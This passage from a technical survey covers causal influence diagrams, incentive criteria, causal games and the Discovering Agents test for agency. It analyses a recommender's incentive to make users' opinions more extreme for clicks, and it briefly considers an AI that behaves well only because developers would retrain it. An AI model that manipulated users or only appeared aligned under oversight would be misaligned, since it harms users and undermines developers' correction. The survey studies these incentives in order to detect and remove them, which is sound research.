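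We can therefore delete the information link from the distance estimate. Pruning a diagram means deleting every information link from a useless observation, and two of the remaining criteria apply to the pruned graph. The agent can do equally well after pruning, because it can treat a useless observation as if it always had the same value. Without pruning, we might conclude that the program has an incentive to tamper with the distance estimate, because the original diagram has a path from the estimate through the decision to the user's fitness.

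### What would the agent respond to?

A variable *X* has a response incentive if every policy that maximises expected utility responds to it. A policy responds to *X* if, for at least one setting of the random noise, an intervention on *X* would change the decision *D*. The graph allows a response incentive on *X* exactly when the pruned graph contains a directed path from *X* to *D*. The agent doesn't have to observe *X* itself, as long as it observes something that *X* affects.

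Everitt and colleagues apply this to the university that predicts applicants' grades. The program observes each applicant's gender and high school. In their hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, which in turn affects the quality of their education, while gender affects neither education nor grades. Pruning removes the link from gender but keeps the link from high school. The program can therefore have a response incentive on race, through the school, but not on gender.

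One definition of fairness, counterfactual fairness, requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's race or gender had been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this requirement for an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Removing the program's access to the high school removes the response incentive on race. But race then has potential value of information, which it lacked when the program had access to the school. If another input turned out to correlate with race, the program could have a reason to use that input.

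A response incentive can also be desirable, as when designers want a system to respond to its off switch. But the criterion does not distinguish a system that shuts down when somebody presses the switch from one that responds in some other way.

### What would the agent control?

A variable *X* has value of control if the agent could expect more utility by choosing the equation for *X* as well as its own policy. If *g* is the new equation, this means that

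max over *π* of E(*U*) < max over *π* and *g* of E(*U* with *g* in place of *X*'s equation).

The graph allows a variable *X* to have value of control exactly when the pruned graph has a directed path from *X* to a utility node. In the recommender, the user's type has value of control. If the system could make every user persuadable, the provocative article would make them all extreme and the chance of a click would rise from 0.74 to 0.9. But the system cannot change the user's type. Similarly, control over an opponent's decision to resign would be valuable to a chess program. Carey and colleagues object that counting such unattainable control overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

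An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence the variable too. Let *X_d* be the value that *X* would take if the decision were *d*. Let *U*(*X_d*) be the utility if *X* took this value while everything else followed from the actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some decision *d* gives

E(*U*(*X_d*)) ≠ E(*U*),

where both expectations take into account what the agent has observed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain this by imagining that the agent makes two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through *X*, and the other has all the remaining effects. If changing the copy that works through *X* changes the agent's expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X*.

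The recommender's optimal decision is to show the provocative article, which gets a click with probability 0.74. If the system still showed that article but users' opinions were what they would have been after the mild one, only 10% of users would have extreme opinions, and the probability of a click would be 0.54. The gain of 0.20 comes entirely from changing opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

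The graphical criterion is that a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Pruning is unnecessary because no directed path that starts at the decision can use an arrow into the decision. In the recommender, the path *D* → *O* → *U* meets the criterion.

### Possible incentives and actual ones

If a graph fails one of these criteria, no model with that graph has the corresponding incentive. If it passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, but the one we are studying may not. Everitt and colleagues say that the graph *admits* the incentive. They also prove that no criterion based only on the graph could correctly rule out more incentives.

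The user's type is an example. Information can flow from *T* through *O* to *U*, so the graph admits value of information for *T*. But a system that knew the user's type would gain nothing, because the provocative article is at least as good as the mild one for all three types. The graph would stay the same if users who already hold extreme opinions instead reacted against provocation and became moderate. Showing everybody the provocative article would then leave 50% of users extreme and get a click with probability 0.70. A system that knew each user's type could raise that probability to 0.74 by showing the mild article to the extreme users, so the information would be worth 0.04.

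| | *T*: does the graph admit it? | *T*: is it present? | *O*: does the graph admit it? | *O*: is it present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Yes | No | Undefined | Undefined |
| Response incentive | No | No | No | No |
| Value of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental control incentive | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The table describes the original numbers. Value of information is undefined for *O* because the opinion comes after the decision.

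The criteria are therefore most useful for ruling out incentives, just as a missing directed path in any causal graph rules out an effect. Large systems tend to have many paths, so a cautious designer could end up with a long list of possible incentives and no way to rank them without numbers.

### Removing an incentive

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive to change opinions by rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks. A separately trained model predicts whether the original user, whose opinions the system has not influenced, would click. The user's later opinion then has no path to the utility, so the system can have no instrumental control incentive on it. The system still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so it has a reason to find articles the user likes.

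The click predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions. One suggestion is to train the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

Removing a system's incentive to change opinions does not give it an incentive to preserve them. If the objective counts the clicks that would follow the mild article, both articles score 0.54 and the system is indifferent between them. If the original user were slightly more likely to click on the provocative article itself, the system would show it every time, and half its users would become extreme as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues say that instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects, so a designer who cares about the user's opinions has to check for side effects separately.

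*MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to justify a training method for reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent that takes several actions can have a control incentive over all the states and rewards that follow each action. The method optimises each action only for its immediate reward and for approval, which can take the longer term into account. The agent can then have a control incentive over the immediate state, the reward and the approval, but not over later states. Experiments are needed to test whether trained models behave this way.

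In both cases the engineers have to change the training, because redrawing the diagram does not change the system. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls such analysis descriptive for that reason, and adds that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

### Diagrams with several agents

In a multi-agent influence diagram, each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent, and each agent tries to maximise its own total utility. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed these diagrams to represent and solve games efficiently. The arrows need not be causal, so *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that shows the true causal structure, which lets us also ask about interventions.

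Causal influence diagrams can rule out some empty threats that game trees cannot. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe a shop that charges full or half price depending on its stock, which the customer cannot see. The customer might threaten to buy only at half price, even when they would be willing to pay full price. In the game tree, the customer does not know which branch they are on, so their decision is not a separate subgame. Subgame perfection, which ruled out the incumbent's threat in the entry game, therefore does not rule out this one. The influence diagram shows that the stock does not affect the customer's payoff once the price is fixed, so we can analyse the customer's decision separately and reject the threat.

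With several agents, the effect of an intervention depends on whether they learn of it in time to change their policies. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market in which a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university reduces their payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard-working worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard-working one and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

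In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university, and the system hires everyone without a degree and would reject anyone with one. Suppose a lottery now sends half of all workers to university:

- If the firm sets its hiring policy before the lottery and cannot change it, the workers who go pay an average of 1.5 and get no job, while the others get 5. The average is 1.75.
- If the firm knows about the lottery when it sets its policy, it hires everyone, because a degree no longer says anything about temperament. The average is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

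Hammond and colleagues distinguish between post-policy and pre-policy interventions. To represent the difference, they add a mechanism variable for each node, which determines how the node depends on its causes. For a decision node, the mechanism variable is the agent's policy. A post-policy intervention changes the node itself and leaves all policies as they were. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and the other agents can change their policies in response. Because a game can have several equilibria, the answer to a question about an intervention is usually a set of values.

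They also apply the method to a plan by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging new and existing customers different prices. Their model is very simple, but it shows how a rule can backfire once firms adapt to it. Before the ban, two insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. After it, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250, because many customers never switch and the rest find switching costly. The average customer's gain from having insurance falls from £52 to about £23. If switching also became free, both insurers would charge £224 and the gain would rise to £72.

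Sometimes only some of the agents know about an intervention, as when an employer hears about the lottery before its rivals do. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the theory to such cases and prove that every intervention is a combination of four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one.

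Causal games have had few practical applications, according to *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025). Researchers have continued to use multi-agent influence diagrams more generally, for instance in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026).

### Which incentives carry over to several agents?

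Response incentives extend most easily to settings with several agents, because their definition already uses post-policy interventions. The other three concepts have no agreed multi-agent version, because their definitions involve a hypothetical change to the situation, such as a new observation or more control, and other agents might react to that change.

In a game, information can have negative value to the player who gains it if another player adapts. Suppose a used car is good or bad with equal probability. A good car is worth 10 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, a bad one is worth nothing to either, and the price is fixed at 4. If neither knows the quality, they trade and the seller gets 4. If the seller secretly learns the quality, the buyer's policy stays fixed. The seller then keeps the car if it is good and sells it if it is bad, for an average of 5, so the information is worth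 1. But if the buyer knows that the seller has this information, the buyer refuses to trade. The seller is left with a car worth 3 on average, so the information is worth −1.

The criterion for an instrumental control incentive can also give a misleading negative result. In the actor-critic system described earlier, the actor's utility is the critic's score for its action. No path runs from the action through the state of the world to that score, so the criterion finds no incentive to control the state. The actor still behaves as though it had one, because the critic learns to predict the reward that each action brings.

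One common way around the problem is to assume that every decision except one follows a fixed policy, but this gives the wrong answer when the other policies adapt. Another, for cases where a single agent makes all the decisions, is to treat its whole policy as one decision, but then we cannot say which of its decisions an incentive belongs to.

Some researchers have extended individual concepts. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proposes a measure based on multi-agent influence diagrams. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete graphical criterion for one agent with several decisions, if the agent remembers enough. It leaves the other concepts, and games with several agents, to future work.

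Three papers supply some of what a general theory would need. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses Koller and Milch's test of strategic reliance. One decision relies on another if a policy that is best for the first can stop being best when only the policy for the second changes. The car buyer's decision relies on the seller's in this sense. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) deals with what agents believe about each other's beliefs, which matters when the buyer is unsure what the seller knows. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) makes the rule for selecting an equilibrium part of the definition of a game. An agent may have an incentive in one equilibrium but not in another, so without such a rule we would have to say whether an incentive counts when it appears in at least one equilibrium or only when it appears in all of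 them.

In the meantime, Kenton and colleagues suggest that the single-decision criteria can be used safely as long as no other mechanism in the system adapts to the hypothetical change in the definition. The car buyer violates this condition if they know what the seller has learned. To check the condition for a real system, a modeller has to find out which parts of the system adapt and what they adapt to.

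## Can an experiment show that a system is an agent?

We can find out which parts of a system adapt, and to what, by changing how the system's world works and observing the result. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, turns this into a test for agency. It informally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe fails this test, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

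The definition builds on Dennett's description of agents as systems moved by reasons. It is stricter than his intentional stance, which requires only that treating a system as an agent helps us predict it. For example, we can accurately predict what the rock does by assuming that it wants to stop the water, as long as nobody changes the pipe.

*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and two co-authors, formalizes the intentional stance by having an observer calculate the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Orseau's group tested the method only in small gridworlds. Kenton and colleagues describe it as a test of compression. For example, if a robot always takes the shortest route to its charger, "it goes to the charger" is a much shorter description than a list of a thousand routes.

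They have two objections to it. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so attributing a goal to it could not make the description shorter. The method also uses only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock as an agent.

### Rules as variables

Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables, like those in causal games, to represent a change in how the world works. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable *V* has exactly one mechanism variable *Ṽ*. The mechanism variable for a decision is the agent's policy.

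The difference between ordinary and mechanism variables is easiest to see when a situation repeats. Suppose a mouse runs the same maze every day and learns from previous days. If we move the cheese on one day, after the mouse has finished learning, we intervene on an ordinary variable, and the mouse cannot prepare for the change. If we change where the cheese *usually* is and let the mouse learn again, we intervene on a mechanism variable. We can measure the mouse's policy by watching it for many days once its behaviour has settled.

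Causal models usually assume that mechanisms do not affect each other. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents break this assumption because their policies depend on what their actions lead to. A mechanised graph therefore allows arrows between mechanism variables. These arrows can form loops, since two players' policies can each depend on the other's.

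An arrow into a policy does not show whether the agent cares about something for its own sake or only as a means. To find out, the experimenter needs structural mechanism interventions, which stop a variable from depending on its ordinary causes. For instance, we could hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse went. An arrow *W̃* → *Ṽ* is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

1. *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* when *W* no longer affects any other ordinary variable.
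2. *Ṽ* stops responding to *W̃* when *V* no longer affects any other ordinary variable.

The first condition picks out things that matter in themselves. The second is met only if *V* adapts because of its effects.

### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so its new position (*X*) matches its decision with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The values of the two decisions are

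right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

A mouse that has learned this goes right. If we put the cheese on the right with probability 0.1 instead, the values swap and the mouse learns to go left. The mouse's policy depends on where the cheese usually is, so we draw an arrow *Ũ* → *D̃*.

To test the ice, we return the cheese to its old probabilities and make the floor icier, so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Going right is now worth 0.30 and going left 0.70, so the mouse heads left because it will probably slip to the right. This change in its policy gives an arrow *X̃* → *D̃*. A smaller change to the ice, such as a slip probability of 0.4, would not have revealed the arrow, because going right would still be the better choice, worth 0.58, and the mouse's policy would stay the same.

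Only one of these arrows is terminal:

| Arrow | Does it remain if the first variable affects nothing else? | Does it disappear if the mouse's decision affects nothing? | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ũ* → *D̃* (usual place of the cheese) | Yes, because *U* affects nothing anyway | Yes | Yes |
| *X̃* → *D̃* (iciness) | No, because the mouse's position no longer matters for getting cheese | Yes | No |

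The mouse therefore wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. The terminal arrow points from the cheese back to the decision, against the direction of *D* → *X* → *U*. This doesn't require backward causation, because the mouse has learned from earlier days. No arrows point into *X̃* or *Ũ*, because neither the ice nor our rule for placing the cheese depends on the mouse's policy.

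### The three algorithms

The first algorithm builds a mechanised causal graph from the results of experiments. For each pair of variables *W* and *V*, we hold every other variable fixed, change *W*, and check whether the distribution of *V* changes. If it does for at least one setting of the others, we draw an arrow from *W* to *V*. We treat ordinary and mechanism variables alike in this step. We then use structural interventions to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

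The second algorithm turns this graph into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through a chain. For the mouse, this gives one agent with the decision *D* and the utility *U*, and *X* is a chance variable.

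The third algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting with an influence diagram and predicting the arrows between mechanisms, which we can compare with the results of an experiment. It relies on strategic relevance, Koller and Milch's term for when the best policy for a decision can depend on how another variable works. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, notes that we can determine strategic relevance from the structure of a game alone.

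The graphical test for strategic relevance is called s-reachability. To check whether *V* is s-reachable from a decision *D*, we add an imaginary new cause of *V*. Then *V* is s-reachable if information can flow from the new cause to one of the agent's utilities that *D* affects, given *D* and what the agent observes before deciding. A new cause of the mouse's position could affect whether it gets the cheese, so *X* is s-reachable. *U* is s-reachable too.

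Now suppose the mouse can see the cheese before it moves. Once we know where the cheese is today, we learn nothing more about the mouse's chances from a new cause of its location. The location is therefore *not* s-reachable, and the algorithm draws no arrow from its mechanism to the policy. This makes sense, because a mouse that can see the cheese does not need to know where it usually is, though it still needs to know about the ice.

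Under the assumptions below, converting an influence diagram to a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram. Converting a mechanised graph to an influence diagram and back is guaranteed to return the same graph only if every mechanism that responds to another mechanism belongs to a decision. Otherwise, the influence diagram may leave out some of these responses.

The first algorithm could take a long time to run. Kenton, a co-author of the announcement, estimated in a reply to a reader that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate includes only the number of pairs of variables, not the number of experiments each pair could require. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 380 ordered pairs, and each could require experiments with up to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 settings of the other 18 variables. More efficient methods exist for systems that satisfy further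 assumptions.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together recover the correct influence diagram if the real system is a game that meets five assumptions.

1. *Agents have separate goals, and each agent's decisions affect its own goals directly enough.* More exactly, if we connect each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, each connected group must contain everything that belongs to one agent. This rules out teams with a shared utility, and agents who benefit only by influencing other people's policies.
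2. *Every agent responds optimally to every change in the mechanisms.* It must learn about the change and then find a best policy, even for situations it would not normally reach. Real animals, people and AI systems meet this condition only approximately.
3. *Agents break ties consistently.* If going left and going right are equally good, the mouse must not switch between them for no reason. An agent that did so could appear to respond to something it does not care about.
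4. *Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.* In other words, nothing except an agent adapts for the sake of its effects. This is very close to what the experiment is supposed to establish, so the theorem cannot reassure somebody who doubts that adaptation of this kind is enough for agency.
5. *The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.* This may be easy in a simulation. For a real website, it would mean being able to choose how people's opinions respond to what they read.

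For systems of this kind, the theorem guarantees that the method finds every decision and utility, assigns them to the right agents, and labels nothing else as a decision or a utility. It gives no guarantee for other systems. Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions under which the method still finds a given decision. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, that variable must matter enough to affect the agent's behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to change the agent's best policy in a way the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the method may also wrongly label some variables as decisions.

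A negative result is therefore hard to interpret. A system that does not adapt may not be an agent, but it may also be an agent that has not noticed the change or that cares about something we left out of the model. We may also have made too small a change, as when the mouse slipped with probability 0.4.

### Thermostats, reflexes and frozen models

The verdict on a simple system can depend on whether we include the process that created it:

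| System | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt together with the process that created it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it ignores a heater that now cools | Yes, designers who knew about the heater would have built a different thermostat |
| Policy from reinforcement learning, frozen after training | In general, no | Yes, training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy |
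| Spinal reflex | No | Yes, evolution in a different world would have produced a different reflex |
| Human | Usually, if somebody explains the change | Yes |

The entry for the reflex comes from Everitt's reply to a question from Carey after the paper appeared. He compared the reflex to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers. He also said he was interested in a theory of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, but his thoughts about it were only half-developed at the time.

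Kenton and colleagues hold that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Learning that a frozen policy is not an agent by itself is therefore not very reassuring for safety, because a policy that training has shaped to manipulate people could go on manipulating them as long as conditions stay roughly the same.

In *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking at how quickly a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. By intervening over different timescales, experimenters could report how fast a system adapts without having to decide once and for all whether to include its origins. A language model with frozen weights could then count as adapting within a single conversation, through its prompt.

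### Two diagrams that misled

Mechanism variables can reveal an incentive that an ordinary influence diagram does not show. For example, Everitt and colleagues propose removing a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues object that whether this works depends on where the predictions come from.

Suppose engineers fit the predictor to ordinary click records. With the numbers from the earlier recommender, users click on a later article 74% of the time after a provocative article and 54% after a mild one. The fitted predictor gives the provocative article a higher score, so the recommender shows it. Now suppose provocative articles instead turned users with extreme opinions into moderates and had no effect on anyone else. Users would then click on a later article 50% of the time after a provocative article and still 54% after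 a mild one. If the engineers refitted the predictor to the new records, the recommender would show mild articles.

The recommender's policy thus responds to how articles change people's opinions, even though the predictor sits in between. If *H* is the user's later opinion, the mechanised graph contains the path *H̃* → *Ũ* → *D̃*. Kenton and colleagues say we can interpret this as influencing people in a goal-directed way. The path disappears if the predictions exclude such effects, as Everitt and colleagues probably intended. But both systems have the same influence diagram, so nobody could tell from it which one a company had built. Kenton and colleagues therefore trust the graphical criteria only when no mechanism except an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms.

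The second correction concerns the actor-critic system. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had questioned the reliability of influence diagrams because the diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the world.

An actor can pull one of two levers. The first leads to a state with a reward of 1, and the second to a state with no reward. The critic learns to score the levers 1 and 0, and the actor pulls the first. We then swap the effects of the levers.

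- If we hold the critic's scores fixed, the actor goes on pulling the first lever. There is no arrow from the mechanism of the state to the actor's policy.
- If we let the critic learn again, it changes its scores to 0 and 1. There is an arrow from the mechanism of the state to the critic's policy.
- If we change the critic's scores ourselves, the actor follows them. There is an arrow from the critic's policy to the actor's.

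The actor and the critic both adapt, but the actor's utility depends on how high the critic scores it, while the critic's depends on how well its scores match the reward. The correct diagram therefore has two agents. The single-agent criteria do not apply to it, so we can no longer use them to conclude that the system has no incentive to control the state. Kenton and colleagues also draw a simpler diagram that omits the critic and treats the whole system as one agent whose utility is the reward. That agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state and the reward.

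Kenton and colleagues did not explain why we may use the simpler diagram, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give an argument in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They call a simple model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if we get the same probabilities whether we intervene on the detailed model and translate the result into the simple model's terms, or translate the intervention first and apply it to the simple model. They prove that the one-agent model meets this condition for the one-step actor-critic system, and that its agent responds optimally to the true reward. We can therefore correctly describe the same system as two agents or one, but only the one-agent description lets us use the single-agent criteria.

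Mechanised graphs also help when a person can override an agent's decisions. An earlier diagram by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt could be read as saying that, before it acts, the agent sees whether it has been overridden. In the mechanised graph, the relevant arrow runs between mechanisms, which shows that the agent's policy responds to how overrides generally work, although the agent cannot tell in advance whether its next decision will be overridden.

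### When the algorithm miscounts agents

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break their first assumption. One is an assistance game, in which a human knows what they want, a robot tries to help by watching what the human does, and both receive the same utility. The first algorithm produces a mechanised graph that Kenton and colleagues believe is right. But terminal arrows connect all the decisions to a single utility, so the second algorithm assigns them to one agent.

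This mistake matters because two agents with the same goal can get stuck on an outcome that a single agent would avoid, as in the earlier game with two identically paid players. A possible fix is to look for loops, where two policies that the algorithm has assigned to one agent each depend on the other. Loops can happen when the decision-makers do not share what they know. Kenton and colleagues left this to later work.

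The second failure involves an agent whose decisions affect its utility only through somebody else's policy. Suppose a supplier chooses the quality of its parts at no extra cost, and a manufacturer that cannot inspect them decides how many to order. The quality affects only the manufacturer's profit, while the size of the order affects both companies. The supplier may still have a reason to care about quality, because if the manufacturer learns that the supplier's policy is to make bad parts, it will order fewer.

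The experiment misses this reason because, when we hold the manufacturer's policy fixed, quality doesn't affect the supplier's income and the supplier has nothing to respond to. The algorithm therefore labels both quality and the supplier's income as chance variables, and the supplier disappears from the diagram. The same could happen to an AI system that behaves well only because its developers would retrain it if it had a policy of behaving badly.

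### Which variables should the model include?

The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. Three modellers who leave out different variables get three different answers:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
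| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the first model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. The second model leaves out the blueprint, so the designer's choice becomes part of the thermometer's mechanism, which therefore responds to the scale. In the third model, the designer seems to want a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake. In general, if we leave out a utility, its direct causes may look like utilities, and if we leave out a decision, its direct effects may look like decisions.

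Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* to argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on a frame. They claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another rules it out. The thermometer is not such a case, because all three models contain an agent and differ only in its decision or its goal. Kenton expects that merging or removing variables will usually change the number of agents but not whether there are any. He has no proof, and *Discovering Agents* warns that the choice of variables may affect whether we discover an agent.

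*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a better example for Abel's claim, in which a mouse finds out where the cheese is and goes there. The algorithm finds an agent if the modeller treats the location of the cheese as a mechanism variable. If the modeller instead treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the graph has no arrows between mechanisms and the algorithm finds no agent, even though the causes and effects are essentially the same. Two of the paper's four authors, MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on *Discovering Agents*, which gives the criticism some weight.

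Carey had raised a similar problem in 2022. To apply the definition to a physical system, we need to know what counts as a policy and as a representation of its effects. For example, we would need to know whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objective answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

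Everitt replied that repetition gives a natural way to separate the two kinds of variable. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first round and what it won. Those results depend on how often each machine pays out. If we leave out the individual results and merge the rounds, we get an arrow from the payout rates to the program's policy. The mechanisms are the variables that stay the same from round to round, so we don't have to identify them by intuition.

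This answer works less well for agents that think during a round. Roman Leventov pointed out, in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, that people can change their policy after a single event, and that other players can plan for this. A frozen language model raises the same difficulty. Suppose we tell it in a prompt that two buttons have swapped functions, and it presses the other one. If we treat the prompt as an ordinary observation, the model is following the same policy as before, which already specified what to do after reading such a prompt. If we treat the prompt as telling the model about a change in its world, the model has adapted. An evaluator would have to choose between these descriptions before the experiment could show whether the model is an agent.

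### From a definition to a working test

Kenton and colleagues worked out what their algorithms would find in systems whose structure they had already specified, rather than starting with measurements from an unfamiliar system. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues call the method theoretical and criticise it for dividing systems into agents and non-agents when agency comes in degrees. They instead score how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. But they concede that interventions have an advantage, since they may distinguish a system's true goal from another that happens to fit its behaviour under one set of conditions.

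Everitt said in 2022 that it was not yet possible to run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but that this was not the main point. He considered it already useful to know that such an experiment could be run in principle, because this makes arguments about agents more precise. The two corrected diagrams support his view, since the researchers found both mistakes by thinking through an experiment without performing it. But a regulator checking a company's claim that its system is not an agent would need the actual results.

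*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the definition as a starting point, but also requires an agent to be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. This is harder to check, because a change in behaviour does not by itself show what a system represents. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that Kenton and colleagues, among others, model agents from the outside and do not explain how a system initiates an action. The objection is fair if we want a theory of how agents work, but an experimental test can still be useful without one.

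Jørgensen and colleagues came closer to a test, though for groups and only in a simulation. Their definition has to exclude the trivial goal of maximising a constant, because any behaviour fits it. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour also changes in response to other mechanisms. They prove that grouping parts that never respond to anything, such as rocks in a pile, cannot create a non-trivial agent, provided the simpler model keeps all the detail about what directly affects the group.

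The simulation contained 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether they could predict the results by treating each country as a single maximiser. They compared the predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same:

| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
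|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which makes voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Countries behaved much like single agents under the first two systems but not under the third. Whether a group counts as an agent can therefore depend on how its members make decisions, which fits the earlier point that a firm maximises profit only if it has resolved its internal conflicts. The test is limited because Jørgensen and colleagues assumed a particular formula for each country's utility, and a country that fits it badly might fit another well. They also discuss applying the framework to groups of language-model agents, where testers would again have to choose which goals to try.

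## Can an open game be turned into a causal influence diagram, and does it show the same incentives?

Nobody appears to have published a direct translation between open games and causal influence diagrams in either direction, but we can convert one to the other through game trees. This conversion preserves the Nash equilibria but loses some of the incentives, because a game tree does not show which variables cause which.

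### Work that comes close

Category theorists have already expressed much of the causal part of causal influence diagrams in category theory. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) defines structural causal models and interventions as string diagrams. Each variable is a box, wires bring in the values of its causes, and an intervention replaces the box with a constant. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) uses similar diagrams to update beliefs and answer causal questions. But a causal influence diagram also needs decisions and utilities.

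*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) does include decisions. It uses string diagrams to solve Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a smaller prize behind. The solution is the action we observe in the best outcomes, which is to leave the smaller prize. Incentive analysis depends instead on what an action causes, and taking the smaller prize cannot change what is already in the box.

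Open games and influence diagrams both leave choices unspecified. Filling in the policies turns an influence diagram into an ordinary probabilistic model, much as fixing the strategies turns an open game into a lens. By contrast, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives decisions probabilities from the start, and stresses that its models are therefore not influence diagrams.

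Hedges and colleagues see a deeper difference, describing string diagrams as algebraic expressions and influence diagrams as pictures of some underlying mathematics. If we cut a string diagram in two, each half is an open game with its own meaning, but cutting an influence diagram can separate a decision from the utility it is supposed to increase.

### By way of game trees

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) converts influence diagrams into game trees and back. To make a tree, we list the variables so that each comes after its parents in the diagram, and branch on each one in turn. If a player has observed the same values at two branching points for the same decision, the player cannot tell the points apart, so they belong to one information set.

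*Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* describes the second step. It turns each branching point into a decision, followed by a choice between the games on its branches. It then assigns each player all of their decisions, requires them to make the same move throughout an information set, and adds argmax as the rule for choosing moves. Both papers prove that their conversions preserve Nash equilibria.

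| | Influence diagram to game tree | Game tree to open game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | Kept | Kept |
| Subgame perfect equilibria | Kept, but the tree may have extra ones | Left to future work |
| Chance events | Kept | Kept only in Bayesian open games |
| Simultaneous moves | Become hidden moves in an arbitrary order | Remain in that order |
| Which variables cause which | Mostly lost, apart from the order | Already lost |

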